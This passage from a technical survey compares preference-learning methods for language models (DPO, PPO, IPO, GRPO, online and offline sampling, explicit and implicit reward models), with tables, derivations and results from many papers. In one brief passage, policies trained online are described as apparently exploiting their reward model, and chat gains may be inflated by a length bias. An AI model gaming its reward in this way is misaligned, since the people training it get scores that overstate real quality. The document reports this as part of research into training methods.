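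PPO's success depended heavily on its settings. With a batch size of 64, PPO lowered the APPS score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. Even with good settings, PPO did not improve on the SFT version of the smaller Code Llama 7B.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, with both methods on five datasets of up to 60,908 pairs. PPO used the same prompts as DPO and a reward model trained on the same pairs. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks; the starting model scored 56.8.

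| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO had a higher overall score than DPO in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average. It was better at coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse at truthfulness (by 2.5).

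The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets of different sizes, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes gave the lowest average and cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Relabelling the same data had as large an effect as switching algorithms. UltraFeedback gives each response an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as honesty. Choosing winners by the average of the separate scores instead of the overall score raised DPO's average from 60.3 to 61.0.

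Ivison and colleagues also tried to increase PPO's advantage. A reward model with 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion was much better at picking the best of 16 answers, but it raised PPO's average score only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly by improving school mathematics scores. Adding unlabelled mathematics and coding prompts did not improve the average. Such prompts helped only in a narrower test, where training on prompts from GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, with a 70B reward model raised GSM8K accuracy from 46% to as much as 62%.

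### Policies that the pairs cannot tell apart

Xu and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument against DPO. They proved that the policies PPO can reach are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. The derivation of DPO shows why PPO's policies minimise this loss. The implicit rewards of the best policy for a reward model differ from the reward model's scores only by a constant for each prompt, so the two fit the preference pairs equally well.

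For the second half, they used an example with three responses and a single pair, in which the first response beats the second.

| | Winner | Loser | Unseen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for the winner and the loser, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. It reaches its minimum whenever $b$ is zero, however the remaining probability is split between the winner and the unseen response. PPO's optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability at the optimum.

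The example depends on that exact zero, which a softmax never produces. Suppose the reference model gives the unseen response a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally. PPO would also write the unseen response 90% of the time if the reward model scored it $8.4\beta$ points above the winner. With $\beta = 0.1$, an overestimate of less than one point would be enough. The theorem also covers every policy that minimises the loss, whether or not training would find it. With free logits, as in the earlier four-response example, DPO would leave the unseen response's logit unchanged and end up close to PPO's policy.

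In a real network, responses share parameters, so training on some responses can change the probabilities of others. When Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a task with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some unseen responses too highly, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

### Why an offline loss may not control the KL penalty

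Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, objected that this argument allows DPO's reward errors to be arbitrarily large. They showed that its conclusion holds even when the errors are small. In their explanation, PPO can measure the KL penalty directly because it samples the policy's own responses. DPO uses probability ratios only for responses in the dataset, so it controls the penalty only if the dataset covers every response the policy might give.

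Suppose again that the reference model never generates the third response, and that DPO has learned the right implicit rewards for the other two. If both implicit rewards then fall by 0.1, their difference stays the same, so the DPO loss does not change. But both probabilities are multiplied by $e^{-0.1/\beta}$, and the third response gets the probability they lose, which is 9.5% of the total with $\beta = 1$ and 63% with $\beta = 0.1$. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases, because the policy now generates a response that the reference model never does.

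PPO's optimum cannot do this if the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$. The reference model pays no penalty, so the optimal policy must do at least as well as the reference model's average reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \quad\Rightarrow\quad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

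Song and colleagues use this limit to bound how far each method falls short of the best policy. The shortfall is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned rewards on the reference model's responses and $C$ is the largest factor by which a policy can raise the probability of any response. RLHF's guarantee is never worse than DPO's and can be much better, because its $C$ covers only policies within the KL limit, while DPO's covers every possible policy.

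The guarantee may still be weak in practice. With scores between -3 and 3 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 60. Song and colleagues note that $C$ can grow exponentially with that limit. A real language model also gives every response some probability, so DPO's divergence can be very large but not infinite.

Their experiments support the argument about the penalty. Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) keeps DPO's loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples without labels or scores. On Reddit summaries with Pythia-2.8B, this raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0 before training, 28.4 after DPO and 30.7 after HyPO. Fresh samples can therefore help even when nobody judges them. HyPO's summaries still won less often than PPO's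 had in earlier work, so the penalty probably accounts for only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

### One loss with fresh or stored samples

PPO and DPO differ in both their losses and their samples. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed the difference in loss by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. They relabelled four public datasets using a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained the offline policies, which had 770 million parameters, directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policies, they trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to label fresh samples.

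Online training generally gave higher win rates than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its best results were higher on all four datasets. The team had tried several settings for the offline runs but used one fixed configuration online, so better tuning is unlikely to explain the lead. They then tested five other explanations:

- **Coverage.** They saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. In their original order, the pairs reproduce the online run. Shuffled, they worked little better than the ordinary offline data, except on the Chatbot Arena dataset.
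- **Quality of the responses.** They generated new pairs with the final online policy, which wrote much better answers than the starting model. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly.
- **Accuracy as a classifier.** The smaller preference model was better at picking winners than the offline policies were. But the offline policies that picked winners most accurately did not write better answers. The online policies wrote the best answers, yet did no better than chance at picking winners in the original pairs.
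- **The contrastive loss.** Online training usually kept its lead when the loss only raised the probability of winners. With this loss, however, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training.
- **Model size.** The gap narrowed slowly as the policies grew to 11 billion parameters, but it did not close.

The shuffling result may not contradict Song and colleagues' emphasis on coverage. The saved pairs cover what the online policy wrote during its own training, but a policy trained on them in a different order may drift towards responses they don't cover. Shuffling also means that the starting model trains on many pairs from much later policies, whose responses it would rarely write.

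Another test supports the same conclusion. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Training on pairs from two later stages of online training worked less well, even though one response was usually clearly better than the other. Shuffling the data slightly did no harm, so the responses did not have to come from the exact current version of the model.

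### How often to refresh the samples

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how recent the model generating the responses needs to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy that generates responses. In offline DPO, all responses came from the starting model. In online DPO, they updated the copy after every training step. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored responses to ordinary chat prompts.

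The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, and scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (with GPT-4 as judge) and Arena-Hard (with GPT-4o as judge).

| Method | Steps between updates | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never updated | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
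| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, updating the copy every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. In chat, updating every 100 steps was too infrequent with the settings used, but updating every 5 or 10 steps gave most or all of the benefit. Less frequent updates save time because the copy can generate many responses in parallel while training continues.

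Online DPO and GRPO performed equally well at mathematics, and each won one of the chat comparisons in the table. The policy gradient therefore had no consistent advantage over DPO when both used fresh samples. The offline pairs came from the same starting model and scorers, so a weaker source or worse labels cannot explain why offline DPO did worse.

The size of the chat gains is uncertain for two reasons. First, the reward model favoured long answers, and responses grew longer during online training. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing which checkpoint to test, and AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for it, but neither correction is perfect. Second, the experiments used only one starting model.

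When the reference model stayed fixed during online DPO on mathematics, the answers sometimes became very short and accuracy fell. Updating it along with the copy reduced this risk.

### Getting online results from offline data

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, argue that changing the loss can make fresh samples unnecessary. They start from prospect theory in psychology, which holds that people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. In their view, online samples are closer than offline data to what people think a model is likely to write, and PPO's clipping happens to mimic this bias. They assume that findings about gambles for money also apply to text, which nobody has tested, but the method can be judged without that assumption.

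The method makes two changes to DPO, GRPO or KTO (a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad). First, every few steps, it replaces the reference model with a copy of the policy from one step earlier. Second, before computing the loss, it clips each token's probability ratio between the policy and the reference model to between 0.22 and 4.48. Tokens whose ratios fall outside this range contribute nothing to the gradient.

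With the first change, if the reference model is only one update old, the implicit rewards reflect only that update. The margin between winner and loser stays close to zero, so DPO's weight stays close to 0.5 and no longer shrinks as the policy learns to separate a pair. The loss also no longer keeps the policy near the original model. Clipping limits how far a token's probability can move between copies, but not over the whole run. This may be why frequent copying improved results but made training less stable.

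Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. Other models generated the offline responses, the policy generated the online ones, and the same reward model scored both. On AlpacaEval 2, the online versions of the three methods won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as the offline versions. With both changes, offline training matched online training for all three. Copying the reference model accounted for most of the improvement, but clipping was also needed to close the gap. The modified offline GRPO ran more than six times as fast as online GRPO.

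The result does not hold for all offline data. Liu and colleagues ranked the responses by their average log-probability per token under the starting model, and training on the lowest quarter gave significantly worse results. The offline data that worked was therefore already fairly likely under the starting model, which is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding about pairs from that model.

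In mathematics, the method still trained on the model's own samples but drew new ones less often. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, ordinary GRPO did significantly worse when it drew new samples every 64 steps instead of every step. The changed version also drew new samples every 64 steps, but it reached about 59% accuracy, the same as online GRPO. Updating the reference model every step caused training to collapse, so the researchers updated it every 12 to 24 steps.

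### Comparisons from 2026

More recent comparisons have not produced a consistent winner. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and on UltraFeedback. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each trained model to its SFT starting point, with the second column corrected for length. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE in which the baseline for each sample is the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt.

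| Method | Helpful and Harmless (%) | UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Offline IPO | 84.5 | 72.4 |
| Online DPO | 81.7 | 69.3 |
| Online IPO | 83.4 | 74.6 |
| PPO | 80.9 | 72.8 |
| RLOO | 84.6 | 70.6 |
| GRPO | 81.6 | 73.3 |

On the first dataset, offline DPO beat PPO and GRPO. On the second, it lost to both, but offline IPO came within a point of them. Such comparisons give different results partly because the ranking can depend on how far the models have moved from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence, and therefore on when training stops. In a separate test, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO while both were still close to the reference model, the opposite of what Tang and colleagues found with IPO. As DPO moved further away, its win rate peaked and then fell, even though it kept getting better at identifying the preferred response in held-out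 pairs.

He and colleagues also found that policies trained online eventually picked the human-preferred response less than half the time. They interpret this as a sign that the policies were exploiting the reward model. They may be right, but Tang and colleagues' online policies were just as poor at picking the preferred response and still wrote better answers.

Their own method, Ultra-DPO, trains on the human-labelled pairs and on fresh samples, which it scores with the policy's implicit reward. It had the highest win rate on both datasets, 87.8% and 77.9%.

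Model size can also change the ranking. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods on school mathematics. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO did slightly worse than the best offline methods and used 46 times as much compute. With 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained with this version of GRPO solved 58.0% of problems, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.8% for DPO. According to the paper, this is because the larger model finds enough correct solutions to learn from its own samples. None of the DPO variants tested at this size was significantly better than DPO.

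*CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, supports using a model's own responses to train it. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings after DPO on its own responses. With responses from aya-3B instead, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero. Those responses had worked well for training aya-3B itself, so poor data quality alone doesn't explain the small gains.

Researchers still disagree about why online training helps. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attributes much of iterated DPO's lead to the separate preference model that labels the new pairs. Most of the online methods compared here add both fresh samples and a separate scorer, so their results cannot show how much each contributes. HyPO and Ultra-DPO improved on DPO with fresh samples and no separate scorer, which suggests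 that the scorer does not account for all of the gain.

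## What a separate reward model adds when the data are the same

Online methods usually add fresh samples and a separate reward model to DPO, but neither brings in new human judgements. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that these additions still help because judging responses is easier to learn than writing them.

### The information argument

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that nothing computed from a dataset can contain more information about people's preferences than the dataset does. A reward model's information comes from the comparisons and the language model it started as, and both are also available to DPO. Compressing the comparisons into a reward model can lose information but cannot add any.

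A learner can have all the information it needs and still fail to find the answer. Filling in more squares of a Sudoku that already has a single solution adds no information, but it makes the puzzle easier to solve.

### Why both routes should reach the same policy

Suppose the reward model and the policy can express the same scoring functions. Reward modelling and DPO minimise the same loss, so they then find the same function. The best reward model $\hat r$ therefore equals the implicit reward of DPO's best policy $\hat\pi$ plus some constant $c(x)$ for each prompt. Substituting this into the numerator of the formula for RLHF's optimal policy gives

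$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} = e^{c(x)/\beta}\, \hat\pi(y \mid x)$$

Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes the constant and leaves $\hat\pi$. With exact optimisation, RLHF therefore returns the same policy as DPO. If several reward functions fit the pairs equally well, each leads to its own policy, but the two methods still have the same set of optima, however few responses the pairs cover.

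Swamy and colleagues prove this with and without a reference model. When there is a reference model, their proof also requires that the policy can represent the best overall solution. The theorem doesn't cover Xu and colleagues' example, in which DPO had optima that PPO lacked, because the example used a response that the reference model never produces. Such a response has an infinite implicit reward, which an ordinary reward model can't represent.

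Reward models and policies usually differ only in their last layer, so it looks reasonable to assume they are equally expressive. Under that assumption, theory predicts that reinforcement learning with a separate reward model and supervised training on the same preference data will perform equally well.

### A test with the same data and loss

Swamy and colleagues tested the prediction on Reddit summaries, using about 93,000 of the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same SFT checkpoint and were trained on the same pairs. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post in the preference data, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair. The loss and its settings stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of each model's summaries that GPT-4o rated above human-written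 ones, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | Not tested |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Extra training steps don't explain the lead. Online DPO starting from the SFT model took as many steps as one pass of offline DPO, and its win rate was 6.4 points higher with the smaller model. Online DPO starting from the offline DPO model took as many steps in total as two offline passes, and its win rate was 7.1 points higher. With 600 test posts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 2 points, so gaps of this size over three runs are unlikely to be due to chance.

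The policy generated all its samples before each online run began, so these runs are online only in a loose sense. The new pairs also differ from the original ones in the source of both their summaries and their labels.

### The rival explanations

Tang and colleagues concluded that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on those samples come from a reward model trained on the old data. In principle, a developer could calculate the best policy for that reward model without sampling. But the calculation would have to cover every possible text, so sampling could still help in practice.

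Song and colleagues attribute the gap to offline DPO's poor control of the KL penalty. This may explain part of it, but the controlled test used the same form of regularisation online and offline.

The new pairs may help by making the best policy easier to find. If so, more of them should help more. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of training examples by adding posts from the SFT dataset, but win rates rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. Further samples of this kind were of little use, though the first batch could still have made the best policy easier to find.

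Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. The original comparisons include summaries from many sources, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset. The 1.4B SFT model wrote both summaries in each pair, and GPT-4o chose the winner. On this dataset, offline DPO reached 56.8%, online DPO from the SFT model 58.8%, and online DPO from the offline DPO model 65.2%. They emphasise the last figure, which shows that a large gain remains on narrow data.

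The other two figures suggest that the source of the responses matters. When the offline pairs came from the model itself, online DPO from the SFT model led by 2.0 points instead of 6.4. But GPT-4o both labelled these pairs and judged the results, so the source of the responses was not the only change. The 65.2% also came after twice as many training steps as the 56.8%, and Swamy and colleagues report no second offline pass on this dataset for comparison.

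The evidence supported the remaining explanation, that reward models generalise better than policies. On held-out comparisons, the 1.4B reward model had a likelihood score of 0.593, compared with 0.567 for a policy trained as a classifier without a reference model and 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward. The reward model was also the best of the three at picking one summary from 25. Swamy and colleagues accept this finding but think it needs explaining itself, since all three began as the same network.

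Part of the difference between the reward model and DPO may come from their training settings. The reward model's learning rate was ten times DPO's and its batches were half the size, so its weights could change more in one pass over the data. Likelihood also depends on how confident a classifier is, not only on how often it picks the right winner.

### Judging as the simpler task

Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one. Computer scientists believe many problems have this generation-verification gap, in which a simple procedure can recognise a good answer but only a far more complex one can produce it. Swamy and colleagues propose that summarization has this gap too.

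A policy has to choose its first token before the rest of the response exists, so its probabilities must take account of everything that might follow. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, write out what this requires. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each token by $e^{q/\beta}$ and rescales. For the last token, $q$ is the reward. For earlier tokens,

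$$q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,q(s \mid x, y_{\le t})/\beta}\big]$$

where $s$ is the next token.

Suppose a response has two tokens and gets a reward of 2 if the second is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reference model gets the second token right 90% of the time after "The" and 10% of the time after "It". With $\beta = 1$, the best policy weights the reference model's probability of starting with "The" by $0.9e^2 + 0.1 = 6.75$ and with "It" by $0.1e^2 + 0.9 = 1.64$. If the reference model chooses each half the time, the best policy chooses "The" 80% of the time. A reward model only has to learn the rule for the second token. The policy also has to learn how often the reference model gets the second token right after each first token, even though neither first token is rewarded directly.

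The two descriptions contain the same information, but one is simpler. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Swamy and colleagues argue that fitting a reward model therefore finds a simple scoring rule, and that reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for such rules, while DPO has to use the same number of preference pairs to search among all policies. They prove that RLHF matches maximum likelihood over this smaller set if the policy can express the best response to every simple rule.

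An experiment that used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of up to 25 summaries suggests that summaries are easier to judge than to write. A 1.4B reward model chose about as well as a 6.9B one, even when a 6.9B policy wrote the summaries, whereas making the policy larger did improve the results.

They then made two predictions about when online DPO should stop outperforming offline DPO. One was for two-word summaries, which should be about as simple to write as to judge. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the pairs for this task. SFT scored 6.3%, offline DPO raised this to 21.9%, and a further round of online DPO raised it to 23.2%, a gain of only 1.3 points.

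The other test made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears, in order, in a new summary. The reward model was not given the reference, so to judge perfectly it would have had to memorise the reference for every post, which would also have made writing a perfect summary trivial. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and a further round of online DPO scored 0.352. A second offline pass scored 0.358, so there was still some room for improvement.

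Both predictions held, but other explanations also fit. Two-word summaries leave the policy little room to drift from the dataset. In the ROUGE-L test, the labels depended on wording hidden from the reward model. If the reward model predicted those labels poorly, training on its choices would gain little under any theory. Shi and colleagues attribute the same result to the policy being unable to express the best solution, so that new samples cannot help it. Measuring the reward model's accuracy in both tests would help separate these explanations.

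### Explicit and implicit reward models

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give a different reason for the gap in accuracy. They compare explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's hidden representation of the whole response, with the implicit reward that DPO trains. They argue that implicit rewards depend too much on the response's exact words.

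Suppose, for example, that every response is one token and training changes only the last layer. A DPO step then changes only the logits of the winning and losing tokens, as in the four-response example. For two tokens that appear in no training pair, the difference in implicit reward stays at zero, so the implicit reward cannot rank them. An explicit reward model scores every response with the same last-layer weights. Training moves these weights along the difference between the winner's and loser's representations, which also raises the score of any unseen response whose representation resembles the winner's.

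With longer responses, implicit rewards can be less accurate than chance. Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, and then reworded the responses. Explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly. Raising the probability of one way of agreeing can lower the probability of others.

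They also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each type ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
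| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Another set of mathematics answers | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit reward models did better than implicit ones when only the wording changed, but not when the subject changed. In RLHF, the policy usually writes new answers to familiar kinds of prompt, which is closer to a change of wording than of subject.

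Razin and colleagues also tested whether an implicit reward model is inaccurate because it must learn to write good answers as well as judge them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. An implicit reward model based on Pythia-1B could not produce a single correct route, yet it identified the correct route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit model.

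A policy can learn to score correct answers higher and still rarely generate them, because implicit rewards measure relative changes in probability. To score correct answers higher by $\delta$, the policy needs to make them at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as before. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so an answer that began with a probability of $10^{-30}$ would still practically never appear.

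A policy can therefore learn to judge answers without learning to write good ones. This weakens Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why reward models are better classifiers, but not necessarily their claim about the number of pairs needed. Both types of model were nearly perfect on the routes, so the test cannot show which learns from less data. The difficulty of writing may also still explain why DPO's policies perform worse, since a developer has little use for a policy that judges well but cannot write good answers.

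### Distilling the reward model into offline training

Zhang separated the two components of online training more directly than Swamy and colleagues had. Zhang used Pythia-2.8B and one-turn dialogues from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, with about 4,700 training prompts. A larger reward model, rather than people, labelled the original pairs and judged the results. Zhang then ran three rounds of iterated DPO with new samples, using a separate reward model to label them in one version and the policy's own implicit reward in another.

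Zhang also tried the reward model without new samples. The method, DP3O, trains a reward model on the pairs and uses its estimate $\hat p$ of the chance that the labelled winner is really better. The policy then moves along

$$\beta\,\big(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p - \sigma(m)\big)\,\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin in DPO's loss. With $\alpha = 1$, this is DPO. With $\alpha = 0$, the reward model's estimate replaces the label. If $\hat p$ is 0.6, training widens the margin until the policy also predicts 60% and then stops, whereas DPO would keep widening it. If $\hat p$ is 0.3, the first step raises the probability of the labelled loser. Copying a model's estimated probabilities in this way is called distillation.

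The win rates below, in per cent, average comparisons with the SFT model and with the winners in the dataset.

| Labels come from | No new samples | Three rounds of new samples |
|---|---|---|
| The original pairs or the policy's implicit reward | 63.3 (DPO) | 66.8 |
| A separate reward model | 68.0 (DP3O) | 72.7 |

The separate reward model and the new samples helped by similar amounts. The reward model added 4.7 points without new samples and 5.9 with them, while new samples added 3.5 points without a separate reward model and 4.7 with one. The comparison isn't exact, because DP3O learns from probabilities and iterated DPO learns from a winner and a loser. Using probabilities in iterated DPO as well raised its score to 74.3.

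DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 0.92 for DPO and 2.67 for iterated DPO. It also scored higher than DPO on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 with larger models, by 2.5 points for Mistral-7B and 1.1 for Llama-3-8B.

A reward model can reduce the noise in preference labels, which is how DP3O can gain without new data or new samples, despite the apparent conflict with the information argument. If people prefer one response 60% of the time, the label on any one pair records only which response was chosen. By pooling evidence from many similar pairs, a reward model can come closer to the 60% figure. Zhang proves that the training objective varies less from one dataset to another if the estimated probabilities are exact. Errors in the estimates carry over to the policy.

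These errors can be severe. When Zhang flipped 30% of the labels, DP3O reached 59.6%, iterated DPO 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. With 45% flipped, iterated DPO fell to 11.3%, far worse than the SFT model it had started from, while DPO reached 37.6% and DP3O 39.9%. Iterated DPO had converted each of the reward model's weak predictions into a definite winner and trained on those labels for three rounds.

Zhang explains the reward model's advantage much as Swamy and colleagues do, arguing that a policy can fit a wider range of preferences and so needs more data to learn the right ones. When every training label was random, DPO learned the labels almost perfectly in three passes, while a reward model stayed at chance. This shows that DPO memorises more easily under those settings, but the reward model might still be able to fit the labels under others, since both had the same large network beneath the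 last layer. The judge in these experiments was also an explicit reward model that followed the Bradley-Terry assumption, which may have favoured a similar model over the policy's implicit reward.

### When one of the models is too limited

Swamy and colleagues' theorem assumes that the reward model and policy can express the same functions. Shi and colleagues study what happens when this assumption fails, still assuming unlimited preference pairs and perfect optimisation. They measure success by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

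| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

If the reward model is too limited, RLHF maximises the wrong scores, and DPO avoids this problem by not using a reward model. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does better, because DPO chooses the policy that best predicts people's choices between the reference model's responses, which may not be the policy that earns the most reward.

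In the four-response example, suppose the policy can change only the logit of D, the best response. With $\beta = 1$ and unlimited pairs from the reference model, DPO raises D's probability from 5% to 31%, while RLHF with the true reward raises it to 36%. The reward after the penalty starts at 0.750 and reaches 1.021 with DPO and 1.026 with RLHF. DPO's loss relative to RLHF is small here, at 0.005, and Shi and colleagues prove only that some loss can occur.

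They also prove that online DPO cannot always remove it. But when the reward model and policy have the same limits, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO. Their online DPO labels new pairs according to people's true preferences, so it gains new human judgements, whereas Swamy and colleagues' version relied on the reward model.

With limited data, the two methods can differ even if both models are expressive enough. Shi and colleagues consider two-token responses described by $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward. If training exploits this sparsity, the reward model can be learned by identifying only those $k$ features. The target for DPO's policy also depends on what might follow the first token, which can involve all $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, the squared error of the reward differences is at most proportional to $k \log d / n$ for the reward model and at least proportional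 to $d/n$ for DPO.

This advantage is larger when fewer features matter. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which between 4.2% and 7.5% of a reward model's features were enough. If 5% of 4,096 features are relevant, $k \log d$ is about 1,700, so the bound for the reward model is lower by a factor of only 2.4, ignoring constants. Reaching that bound also requires searching through possible sets of features, which quickly becomes impractical. The guarantee for a practical method is weaker and doesn't establish an advantage in the range of $n$ where DPO's lower bound applies.

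Experiments with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) mostly matched the theory. RLHF outperformed online DPO when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. Online DPO did better when they trained only the last layers of the reward model and left the policy unrestricted. Reward models also predicted preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards when both were trained on only a few thousand pairs.

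### Accurate scores that give almost no gradient

A reward model can rank responses perfectly and still work poorly for policy gradient training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace the problem to reward variance, which measures how much the reward model's scores vary across the policy's own responses to a prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the policy gradient also depends on the distances between them.

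In the four-response example, the true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a variance of 0.79 under the policy. Suppose a reward model gives A, B, C and D scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and keeps its large differences for gibberish that the policy never writes. It ranks every pair correctly, but the variance falls to 0.0079 and the gradient on the logits becomes

$$(-0.0375,\; +0.0075,\; +0.0188,\; +0.0113)$$

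which is a tenth of its previous size. A different reward model wrongly ranks B above C, with scores of 0, 2, 1 and 3. Its gradient is $(-0.450, +0.330, +0.015, +0.105)$. For a small step with the same learning rate, this raises the true reward about eleven times as fast as the perfectly accurate model does. It even beats the true rewards by 7%, because its scores for A and B, the policy's most common responses, are further apart.

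With free logits, the sizes of the gradient's components add up to the average distance between a response's reward and the mean reward. That average can't exceed the standard deviation, so low variance means a small gradient. Razin and colleagues extend the argument to real language models, proving that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance raised to the power $-1/3$. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long.

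Multiplying every score by ten would restore the gradient in the example. But developers estimate the gradient from samples, and Razin and colleagues warn that scaling also amplifies the noise in the estimate. In their preliminary tests, scaling did not change the pattern of results.

Pythia-2.8B was trained with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, with a strong public reward model treated as the true reward. Other reward models were trained on different mixtures of pairs labeled by that model, and all the scores were put on the same scale. Another reward model, perfectly accurate but with low variance, was built by compressing the gaps between the true rewards.

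| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's samples (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback pairs | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
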